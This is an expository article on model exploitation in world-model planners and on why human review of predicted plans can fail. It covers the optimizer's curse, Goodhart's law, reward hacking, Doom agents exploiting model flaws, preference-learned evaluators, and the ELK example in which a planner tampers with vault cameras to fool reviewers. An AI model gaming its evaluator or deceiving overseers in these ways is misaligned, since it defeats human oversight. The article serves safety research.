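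When all the errors are equally large, shrinkage corrects the prediction but keeps the candidates in the same order, so the choice stays the same. It can change the choice when some predictions are less reliable than others. For example, suppose one plan has an estimate of 3 and an error of standard deviation 1, and another has an estimate of 4 and an error of standard deviation 2. With true values spread as before, the estimates shrink to 1.5 and 0.8, so the planner should pick the first plan, even though its original estimate was lower.

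To correct the prediction, the designers need to know the average true value of the candidates, how much the true values vary, and how large the errors are. Ben-Haim points out that these are difficult to know. If the designers believe the errors have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, they will divide the prediction by two when they should divide it by five. The plan chosen from 100 candidates would then have a corrected prediction of 2.80 and a true value of 1.12.

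They could estimate these quantities by carrying out some random plans and comparing the results with the predictions. But the candidates in the thirtieth round of a cross-entropy search are very different from random plans, and the world model may be better or worse at predicting their results.

It is also hard to correct a video for this optimism. Designers can change "6 minutes" to "8 minutes" on a map, but there is no obvious way to make a similar adjustment to a video of a gripper lifting a cup. They could add a caption with the past success rate of plans with this score, but the reviewer would still see the gripper lift the cup.

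### When more search makes the result worse

The optimizer's curse is a mild problem if the errors are small and random, because a high predicted score is still a sign of a good plan. A planner can do much worse if its world model is badly wrong about a few unusual plans. *Model exploitation* is a planner's tendency to choose plans that score well only because of such errors.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) draws a distinction that fits these two problems. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. In the *regressional* form, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, which is the optimizer's curse. In the *extremal* form, selecting for a high measure leads to conditions where the measure and the goal are no longer related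 in the same way.

A relationship that a world model has learned can fail outside the ordinary range in two ways. It may be a simplification that works only within that range. For example, a model trained on a robot moving at 6 kilometres an hour might predict that doubling the speed doubles the braking distance, when it roughly quadruples it. Or the relationship itself may change, as it does where a pavement meets a canal.

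Suppose the delivery robot's town has a canal. The robot has never driven into it, so the world model has no data about water and treats the canal as a flat, empty surface that is quick to cross. One candidate plan in a thousand crosses the canal. The world model gives these plans a value of 10, but their true value is −5. All other candidates follow the normal distributions used above and almost never reach an estimate of 10, so the planner picks a canal route whenever it samples one.

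| Candidates | Chance of choosing the canal | Average predicted value | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.01 | −2.32 |
| 9,000 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | −5.00 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 slightly improves the true result. Beyond 100, more search improves the predicted result but makes the true result worse. A test on randomly drawn plans would barely reveal this problem, because canal routes are so rare that they raise the average prediction error by only 0.015.

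Halving every prediction doesn't help here, because the canal route falls from 10 to 5 and still beats the best ordinary plan. A designer who knew about the problem would correct a prediction of 10 to −5, since only canal routes score that high, but that designer would have put the canal into the world model instead. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point about the two forms of Goodhart's law. Regressional failure seems the easiest to beat, because ordinary Bayesian statistics can correct for it, while extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change comes suddenly as the optimisation gets stronger.

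The shape of the error distribution matters as well as the average size of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this shape determines whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless or harmful. Harm is more likely when the errors have a long tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely good plan.

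One safeguard is to train a second world model on separate data and use it to score the chosen plan. This helps with random errors, because a plan that the first model overrated by chance is no more likely than any other plan to be overrated by the second. It fails if both models make the same error, such as classifying a canal as a road.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large this kind of failure can be. The paper examines algorithms that assign refugees to cities, using a statistical model to predict who will find work where. In a simulation where no assignment could do better than a random one, the usual evaluation, which scores the chosen assignment with a model fitted to past data, still showed employment gains of around 60%. Published evaluations of the real algorithms had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

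Bastani and colleagues also constructed examples in which false gains appear even though the model is accurate and stable on past data and a separately trained model evaluates the decisions. The model's bias is small for the kinds of decision in the data, but optimisation produces different kinds. None of this proves that the real refugee algorithms don't work, and the developers of one of them have since produced estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

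### Fireballs that never come

The best-known example of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent to play Take Cover, a scenario in the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

The agent learned to play without touching the real game:

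1. A player acting at random recorded 10,000 attempts at the real game.
2. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A world model learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die.
4. An evolutionary search adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller to survive as long as possible inside the world model.
5. Ha and Schmidhuber then put the controller into the real game.

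In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some simulated games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller made the fireball disappear by moving. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber think such tricks were easier to find because the controller could read the world model's internal memory.

To fix this, they made the world model less predictable using a setting called the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next state. A trick that depends on an exact sequence of states should stop working when that sequence varies. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures. The table gives average scores and the spread between games.

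| Temperature | Score inside the world model | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers that looked almost perfect inside the world model did no better than chance. The controller with the best real score had looked mediocre in the world model.

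The top row is slightly different from the canal example. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters don't shoot, no matter what the player does, so almost any controller would get a near-perfect score without the evolutionary search having to find a flaw in the model. The disappearing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because the controller had to move in a particular way to make them disappear.

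Ha and Schmidhuber also couldn't have chosen the temperature from scores inside the world model alone. They needed to test agents in the real game. For harder tasks, they suggest running the trained agent in the real environment, retraining the world model on what happens, and repeating. When an agent tries its trick in the real game, the results soon supply the missing data about fireballs. But when a robot is about to enter a canal, a review is supposed to stop it before it can collect that kind of data.

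### A reversed ranking of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a good enough world model could rule out exploitation. It defines exploitation by comparing policies, which here give a probability for each action in each state. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average in reality, with later rewards counting for less, and let $\hat{J}(\pi)$ be the total that the world model predicts. The world model is *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

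$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi).$$

So one policy is better in practice, but the world model ranks the other higher. Prediction errors, whatever their size, lead to the wrong choice only if they change the ranking. A world model that predicts every journey five minutes too short still ranks the journeys correctly. But if the schoolyard's far gate is locked and the detour raises that route's real cost from 6 to 17, the planner still ranks it ahead of the main road, which is now the better route at 14.

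Under the main theorem, reversals are almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. A set is large enough if it contains one policy and every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. The exceptions are when the world model already ranks all the policies correctly, or when either its ranking or the true one gives every policy the same value.

A small example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a policy has two adjustable settings, $x$ and $y$. In reality, raising $x$ by 1 improves the result by 1 and $y$ has no effect. The world model wrongly predicts that raising either by 1 improves the result by 1. If we lower $x$ by 1 and raise $y$ by 2, the world model predicts an improvement of $-1 + 2 = 1$, but the real result gets worse by 1. Such an adjustment exists whenever the true and predicted directions of greatest improvement differ. If the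 two directions match everywhere, the world model must rank all policies in their true order.

Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in the same state, doesn't avoid the problem. But the theorem guarantees only that a reversed pair of policies exists. The difference between the two may be tiny, and the policy the planner ranks highest may still be the best one. The proof also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, so it doesn't cover continuous actions such as steering angles, or most of robotics.

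The theorem doesn't apply when a planner compares 300 fixed action sequences, because that set of options is finite. In that case, a simple margin between two options can be enough to ensure they are ranked correctly. The schoolyard route led the main road by 8 points, so the planner can't put them in the wrong order if each prediction is off by less than 4.

### How this differs from reward hacking

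*Reward hacking* is defined the same way, except that an error in the evaluator's score, rather than in the world model, reverses the ranking of two policies. The crowded schoolyard was an example, because the robot's evaluator didn't penalise it.

Model exploitation and reward hacking are less alike mathematically than their definitions suggest. A policy's total value is a weighted sum of the rewards, which designers can set to any numbers. The model's predictions are probabilities, which must add up to 1, and changing one affects every later step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that every case of exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking, but some cases of reward hacking have no matching case of exploitation. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, a wrong reward can reverse the ranking of two policies, but a wrong prediction of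 what a button does cannot.

They also differ when the agent has only a finite set of policies. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, some simplified reward always changes the ranking of the policies without reversing any pair. The 2026 paper corrects a small gap in their conditions and shows that the guarantee doesn't carry over to world models. Its counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible world model ranks correctly. The guarantee fails there because no world model can change the ranking, which also makes exploitation impossible.

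A reviewer can reject a reward-hacking plan when an accurate preview shows the harm, such as the robot heading into a crowd. In model exploitation, however, the preview shows the world model's incorrect prediction, so a locked gate may appear open.

### How far ahead the guarantee reaches

The paper also offers a weaker guarantee, which ignores small reversals. A world model is *ε-exploitable* if one policy is better than another by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality but worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model. Whether such a reversal can happen depends on how wrong the model is and how far ahead the agent looks.

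Let $\delta$ be the largest error, over all states and actions, in the probability that the world model gives to any set of next states. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The *effective horizon* is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ means a horizon of 10. There is no ε-exploitation if the horizon is at most

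$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the probabilities are off by at most one percentage point ($\delta = 0.01$) and the designers tolerate reversals up to $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the world model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps. The paper's rule of thumb, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives 10 and 100.

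The definition alone would allow the world model to score a policy slightly higher than another that is actually much better. The proof rules this out, because within the safe horizon no policy's predicted value is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The planner's choice can therefore fall short of the best policy by at most $2\varepsilon$, which in this example is 2 points out of a possible 11.

The formula is the best possible for its assumptions, but it often overstates how large a particular model's reversals can be. In one of the paper's small examples, $\delta$ was 0.14 and the formula ruled out only reversals larger than 5.58, although the world model ranked every policy correctly.

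The bigger problem is that $\delta$ is the model's largest error in any situation. If the world model assigns probability 1 to the robot getting across the canal, and the true probability is 0, then $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon with $\varepsilon = 1$ falls to two steps, however accurate the model is on dry land. Measuring $\delta$ would require testing the situations that are missing from the data.

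One response is to keep the planner away from those situations. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) train several networks on different resamplings of the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that data are scarce. They cut off a rollout when it enters a region of high disagreement or accumulates too much uncertainty, so only model errors in the remaining region can affect the plan. They report that a small unicycle robot learned to race with this approach after 11 minutes of real driving, and beat a conventional controller. The method relies on the networks disagreeing where they are wrong, so it could miss errors that they all share.

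### What a good preview is worth

The plans a reviewer sees are not typical of the plans the planner considers. In the canal example, one candidate plan in a thousand drives into the water, but when the planner compares 1,000 candidates, 63% of the plans that reach the reviewer drive into the water.

Selection doesn't always change what a particular score means. In the normal case, with the distributions known, a plan predicted at 3.55 has an expected true value of 1.77 whether it was the best of 100 candidates or picked at random. But a reviewer rarely knows how good the available plans are on a given day. Suppose all routes are easy on some days and hard on others, so that the average true value varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1. A random plan predicted at 3.55 then suggests an easy day, and its expected true value is about 2.4. The best of 100 candidates would be predicted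 at about 3.55 even on an ordinary day, so the same score is much weaker evidence of an easy day, and the expected true value is only about 1.8.

The reviewer can still catch errors that look wrong. Someone who knows the town would reject a line across the canal, and a Doom player would wonder why a fireball dissolved in mid-air. But if the world model predicts a paved towpath where the real one is muddy, the preview looks like any other good route. A three-second clip can also look fine because the monsters haven't fired yet. The planner's search doesn't favour either kind of error, but repeatedly rejecting the visible ones would leave more of the hidden ones.

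A fairer way to judge how much to trust a preview is to compare the planner's past predictions for the plans it chose and carried out with their actual results. That record applies only to searches of a similar size. If a faster computer lets the canal robot search 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the average preview looks almost twice as good, but the average true result falls from 1.13 to −2.32.

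## How far prediction and outcome diverge in tested planners

The canal robot and its numbers are invented. In 2026, several research groups looked for the same effect in working planners by letting them search for longer and then executing the plans in a simulator.

Experimenters can separate the world model's errors from the evaluator's. If they score the predicted and real results with the same evaluator, any gap between the scores comes from the world model. If they plan with the exact simulator in place of the world model, any failures come from the evaluator or the search.

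### Executing the plan after every round

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) compared predicted and real results for DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, using the models as their developers had released them and the usual cross-entropy search of 300 candidates and 30 rounds. They saved the plan after each round and executed all 30 from the same starting point. Each plan was 25 actions long and the agent didn't replan, so it carried out exactly what a reviewer would have approved.

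In the Wall task, an agent has to reach a goal by going through a door between two rooms. The plan worked on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds. It worked on 39% after 30 rounds, although the predicted cost had kept falling, and on 28% after 60 rounds. Success fell much less on two other tasks, from 68% to 64% when a robot arm had to move a cube and from 80% to 77% in TwoRoom, another task with a door.

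Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. The term comes from images that researchers optimise until a classifier confidently mislabels them. To measure how often a search ends with such a plan, they count the problems that the planner solved after some round but failed with its final plan. On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems after at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them (52%). In all 61 cases where they could compare the two plans, the world model gave the failing plan a lower cost than the earlier successful one.

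That 52% somewhat overstates the harm from extra search. A plan can alternate between working and failing from round to round, and a problem solved even briefly counts as lost if the final plan fails. The planner solved about 83 problems in its best round and 58 at the end, a net loss of about 25. Someone who approves the final plans still gets only the 58 solved at the end.

*CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a planner that improves its action sequences by following the slope of the predicted cost. Write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as

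$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's optimism about that plan. A step can lower the predicted cost by making the plan better or by making the model more optimistic, and the planner can't tell which. Over 720 planning problems, the average real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The later steps were mostly wasted, but they did little damage.

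### The faulty labels behind the Wall result

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the training data. In the recorded camera frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The world model learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent's position. The search found plans that exploit this error with actions that are too large. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

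With the same search, fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original labels made little difference. So most of the losses came from one defect, which the standard test on held-out data had not revealed.

A test on recorded data can miss errors in plans that the data don't cover. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a model with no error on the recorded data can still score a terrible plan as good. Tian and colleagues saw a mild case of this in TwoRoom. Recomputing some of the model's internal statistics cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of lost problems rose from 7% to 10%.

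Forbidding actions outside the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall to 37%. With the cube, the share stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the planned actions had been outside that range. The cube plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

### What the failing plans looked like

Tian and colleagues also tested whether a failing plan can be detected from its prediction. For problems that the search had solved at some round, they checked whether a score could separate the later plans that still worked from those that failed. The table shows how often each score would rank a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

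| Score | Wall | Cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other tests for unusual predictions | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The planned actions were slightly more informative on Wall, at up to 0.63, but reached at most 0.56 with the cube. The world model predicted ordinary successes for the failing plans. The predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real frame in all but one of these plans on Wall and in 95% with the cube.

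No human reviewers took part, so any conclusion about how well people could judge a plan from decoded pictures is an inference. If the decoder turns a realistic latent state into a realistic picture, it would presumably show the agent at the goal whether or not the plan works. A reviewer who saw only that final picture would do little better than guess. The earlier pictures might reveal more if people notice impossible physics, such as an agent passing through a wall. But the Wall defect concerns how far the agent moves for a given action, and a picture of the agent doesn't show the action.

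### Reading the actions back

The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose, the *round-trip check*, uses this missing information. It asks whether the predicted movement is one that the planned actions would produce:

1. A small network learns from recordings to look at two consecutive latent states and infer the actions between them.
2. During planning, this network reads the actions back from each pair of consecutive predicted states.
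3. The planner compares them with the actions it had planned.
4. It adds a penalty for any mismatch to the plan's cost.

These world models predict only one state for every five actions, which complicates the comparison. Moving one unit five times and moving five units at once can lead to the same place, so the two states can't reveal the individual actions. The network therefore recovers only their sum. If $g$ is the network, $\hat{z}_t$ a predicted state, $s(a_t)$ the sum of the five actions planned from it and $H$ the number of such blocks, the mismatch is

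$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2.$$

The planner then minimises the predicted cost plus $\lambda r(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

As a simplified example, suppose the network has learned from the camera frames that the agent moves two units per unit of action. One block of a plan contains actions that add up to 10, and the world model wrongly predicts a movement of 10 units. The network infers that this movement requires actions that add up to 5, so the mismatch for this block is $(5-10)^2 = 25$. A correct prediction of 20 units would give a mismatch of 0.

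The table shows all thirteen tested combinations of world model, task and search method. JEPA-WM is a third released world model, and MPPI is a search method that weights every candidate by its score instead of keeping only the top scorers. "Lost" is the share of problems solved at some round that the final plan failed. The last two columns give the final plan's success rate without and with the check.

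| World model and task | Search | Lost | Alone | With check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
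| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helped all seven planners that lost 14% or more. It did not significantly help the other six, and most of their success rates fell. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest first executing the plans from every round on about 50 problems to find out whether a planner needs the check. This requires a safe place to execute bad plans, such as a good simulator.

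On Wall, the check worked without corrected labels and added only 0.2% to planning time. Penalising disagreement among five world models, a more common precaution, reached 0.61 on the same problems.

The check's task is easier than a reviewer's because it only has to rank bad candidates below good ones within the same search. It also adds no outside evidence, because the small network learns from the same recordings as the world model and may make the same mistakes.

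### Correct predictions with misleading scores

Some planners fail even when the world model makes no mistakes, as Alrasheed and colleagues' robot arm often did with distant targets. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that a planner using straight-line distance to the goal in latent space succeeded slightly less often in TwoRoom with exact predictions than with a learned model's. The agent stopped at places where moving towards the goal would at first have increased this distance. With the learned model, the planner solved 11 of the 16 problems it had failed with exact predictions, presumably because the model's errors carried the agent past these places.

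*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that changing only the evaluator raised a planner's success rate from 26% to 98% for goals 100 steps away. With a less accurate world model, however, the planner succeeded only 34% of the time with the new evaluator, compared with 70% with a simpler one. The new evaluator was a neural network, and it scored predicted states inaccurately when they drifted from the real ones.

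In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied evaluators that learn from people's preferences. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one, and a network learns to score that clip higher. Their planner used the true simulator, so every prediction was exact.

Their planner starts from a *cloned policy*, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it draws 256 random variations on what this policy would do over the next 20 steps. It scores them and executes the first action of their weighted average. If $\hat{J}_i$ is the score of variation $i$, its weight is

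$$w_i \propto e^{\hat{J}_i / \lambda}.$$

A smaller $\lambda$ makes the search rely more on the top scores. If two variations score 2 and 1, the better one gets 1.4 times the weight of the other when $\lambda$ is 3, and practically all of the weight when $\lambda$ is 0.01.

The table shows the average true return, which the planner is never given. Cheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots, with labels from crowd workers. In the other tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate, and the labels come from a program that makes some mistakes or from the researchers, who compared clips without knowing which was better.

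| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 from a person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 from a program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search with a learned evaluator did worse than the cloned policy in every row. The last column shows that the search itself usually helped, except on Hopper, where the robot tended to fall over after the 20 steps that the planner could predict.

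The drawer with human labels is the most striking case. The cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10 runs and gentle search did so in 20 of 20, but under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20. The arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle. An exact preview would at least show a reviewer that the gripper was not touching anything, but the planner replaces its 20-step plan after every action.

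### Why 97% accuracy gave no warning

The evaluator for that drawer agreed with the person on 97% of the comparisons that Bakshi and Bose had held back for testing, the best result of any they trained. The person's choices were also 97.6% correct. But the person could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by their true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never opened the drawer when they left out those 55 pairs, but still opened it in 6 of 10 runs when they left out 55 random pairs instead.

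Clear-cut comparisons are easy to get right, but the planner chooses among 256 variations on a single plan, and nearly all comparisons between them are close. One evaluator trained on 500 of the program's labels had a test accuracy of 88%, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns.

Bakshi and Bose also derive how much damage such errors can do. Let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the improvement that the scores predict, compared with giving all $N$ candidates equal weight, and let $\Delta$ be the true improvement. If the evaluator's errors vary between candidates with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, and the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best $k$, then

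$$\Delta \;\ge\; \hat{\Delta} - \sigma_e \sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}.$$

Suppose the scores of 256 candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and $\sigma_e$ is 0.5. The top candidate has a predicted improvement of about 2.8, but its true result could be as much as 5.2 worse than average. If the planner uses the best 64 candidates instead, the predicted improvement is only about 1.3, but at least 0.4 is guaranteed. The 5.2 and 0.4 are worst-case figures, and the formula applies to a single candidate drawn from the chosen group, while the real planner executes an average of the group.

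No fix worked in every test. Lowering the score where five evaluators disagreed let the planner open the drawer in all 10 runs with labels from a program, but in only 1 with labels from humans. The five evaluators had learned from the same labels and shared many mistakes. Using half of the 500 labels on clips of the planner's own behaviour raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised it to 975, higher than the cloned policy's return.

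The safest fix was to rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates, measure how often the evaluator agreed with the rankings, and limit the search accordingly. When the true reward supplied the rankings, the arm succeeded in all 50 runs in each of its three settings, though with the human-labelled drawer it did so by not searching.

Rankings from people were less reliable. When the person who had labelled the training clips also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs, but with a second person's rankings it opened in all 10. Close calls were again part of the problem, since both people called about 70% of the pairs ties. After a statistical correction for ties, the drawer also opened in all 10 runs with the first person's rankings.

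### Planners that lost little

Extra search often does no harm. Two of the planners that Tian and colleagues tested still solved every problem they had solved with less search, though each was tested on only 50 problems. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026), a planner for Push-T succeeded on 96% of its problems after 8 rounds and the same share after 30.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked directly for model exploitation and found little. Their planner takes five candidates from a trained policy and improves each with one gradient step on its predicted return. They compared predicted and actual returns over 30 episodes of a task that requires swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright, and they call the differences "quite small". They think this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

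This result comes from one task and a planner that searches unusually little. The tested planner uses 75 world-model predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for an older planner on the same task. The tested planner also averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000, so the result provides little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for a planner that does the task well.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* compares different search methods on two tasks in which a robot drives to goals while avoiding hazards. All the methods overestimated their returns, by 2.05 to 2.19 for plans of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 for plans of 30 steps. These overestimates are large, since a whole episode typically earned between 0.4 and 2.6. The paper attributes them to a value network deliberately trained to predict better-than-average outcomes.

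Between 93% and 98% of the same robots' collisions and other violations came within a few steps of a plan that the world model had predicted would break the safety rule. The planners executed those plans because they had found nothing better, and an approval gate could have stopped them. It would also have stopped many harmless plans, because only about one in 30 plans with a predicted violation led to an actual one. Among plans with no predicted violation, about one in 2,000 did.

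These warnings were informative because the danger still appeared in the prediction after the planner had searched for a plan that avoided it. The predictions on Wall were uninformative because the search had removed every sign of failure from them. A bad prediction for the chosen plan is therefore stronger evidence of failure than a good prediction is of success.

### What separates the cases

The amount of search doesn't explain the differences by itself. With the same 30 rounds, the planner lost 52% of the solved problems on Wall and none in PointMaze. Losses also require a prediction error that the planner can reach and that favours some plans over others. On Wall, faulty labels caused such an error, and correcting them removed most of the losses. The driving robots' overestimate may have been about the same for every plan, which would leave the plans' ranking unchanged.

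Staying close to familiar behaviour probably helped Spieler and Behnke, but it isn't enough on its own. Bakshi and Bose also started from a trained policy, but the drawer stayed shut. In their window-opening task, hard search improved the result even though most of the states were unlike the labelled data. The evaluator's ability to rank the planner's own candidates predicted the effect of a little search much better than its test accuracy did. More labels can improve that ranking, but not reliably. With 2,000 labels, hard search became safe for the drawer task but still ruined the plate task.

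Replanning can mask a world model's errors. The success rate on Wall was 88% when the planner made a second plan from a new observation and stopped each search after 10 rounds. A planner can't replan when a person approves one complete plan, so the results without replanning are the relevant ones for an approval gate. Replanning helps much less when the evaluator is bad. In the drawer task, the arm observed its true position at each of 150 steps, but the evaluator kept scoring the empty space in front of the handle too highly.

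## Plans selected for looking good to the reviewer

In the drawer task, an exact preview would have shown the reviewer a gripper pulling at air. With other bad plans, the prediction is accurate and the reviewer reads it correctly, but the preview doesn't show the harm.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem with a running example in which cameras film a diamond in a vault. A world model predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner looks for actions that lead to a view people would like. The planner can get a view of the diamond in its place by keeping a robber out, or by tampering with the cameras so that they show a diamond whatever happens in the room.

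Suppose the planner picks tampering and the reviewer watches the predicted footage. The preview shows the prediction the planner scored, and the reviewer correctly sees a diamond in it. The agent then carries out the approved actions, and the cameras show what the world model predicted. But the footage doesn't show whether the diamond is still in the room, which is what the reviewer cares about. A list of the planned actions might reveal the tampering if it were short and simple, but the example is about plans too complicated to check that way.

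### A predicted view and a predicted fact

Many different states of the room produce the same picture on the cameras. A commenter on ARC's announcement of the report describes the reviewer as inferring the state most likely to have produced the picture. This works well for ordinary footage because vaults rarely contain fake diamonds.

Misleading camera images, which would otherwise be unusual, become more common when a planner scores plans by their predicted images. Suppose that guarding the vault gives a 90% chance that the cameras still show the diamond after an hour, because one robber in ten gets past the guard. Tampering with the cameras gives a 99% chance, so the planner chooses tampering and leaves the diamond unguarded. If the robbers become more skilled and guarding works only 60% of the time, tampering still scores 99%. Another contributor argues more generally that as tasks get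 harder, good outcomes become harder to reach, while faking the view stays about as hard.

The mistake can also happen without any tampering, as it did with the robot arm that scored pictures from a single camera.

### Getting the model to report the facts

A world model that correctly predicts footage from a tampered camera must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues call such facts *latent knowledge* and therefore ask how to train a model to report them. One could use answers supplied by people to train a second network, the reporter, to read the world model's latent state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

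A reporter that works out what a person watching the footage would say can do as well in training as one that translates the latent state into a true answer.

| Situation | True answer | Answer a viewer would give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody enters the vault | yes | yes |
| A robber carries the diamond out in full view | no | no |
| A robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake | no | yes |

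Training on the first two rows can't distinguish between the reporters. As Scott Alexander explains in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), such training doesn't reward the AI for reporting the truth over what its questioner believes. The third row makes things worse if its labellers are fooled too, because the reporter that imitates them then fits the labels better. Examples in which investigators later found the fake would help, but only against tricks that investigators can uncover.

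ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outside solutions and described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy ARC had thought of, it could describe a model that would answer simple questions wrongly despite having the right information. ARC also said that such cases might never come up in practice, so the worst-case standard is demanding.

ARC limits the problem to questions with unambiguous answers. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, says in the discussion that people needn't understand the robber's technology as long as they can understand the outcome, that the diamond is gone. Charlie Steiner, another participant, worries that even "the same diamond" depends on how people define it, and that a search could find cases where the definition fails. A reviewer of the delivery robot's plan can ask the fairly clear question "Did it touch anyone?", but "Was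 it considerate?" is ambiguous. The reviewer also has to think of the right questions, since even an honest reporter answers only what it is asked.

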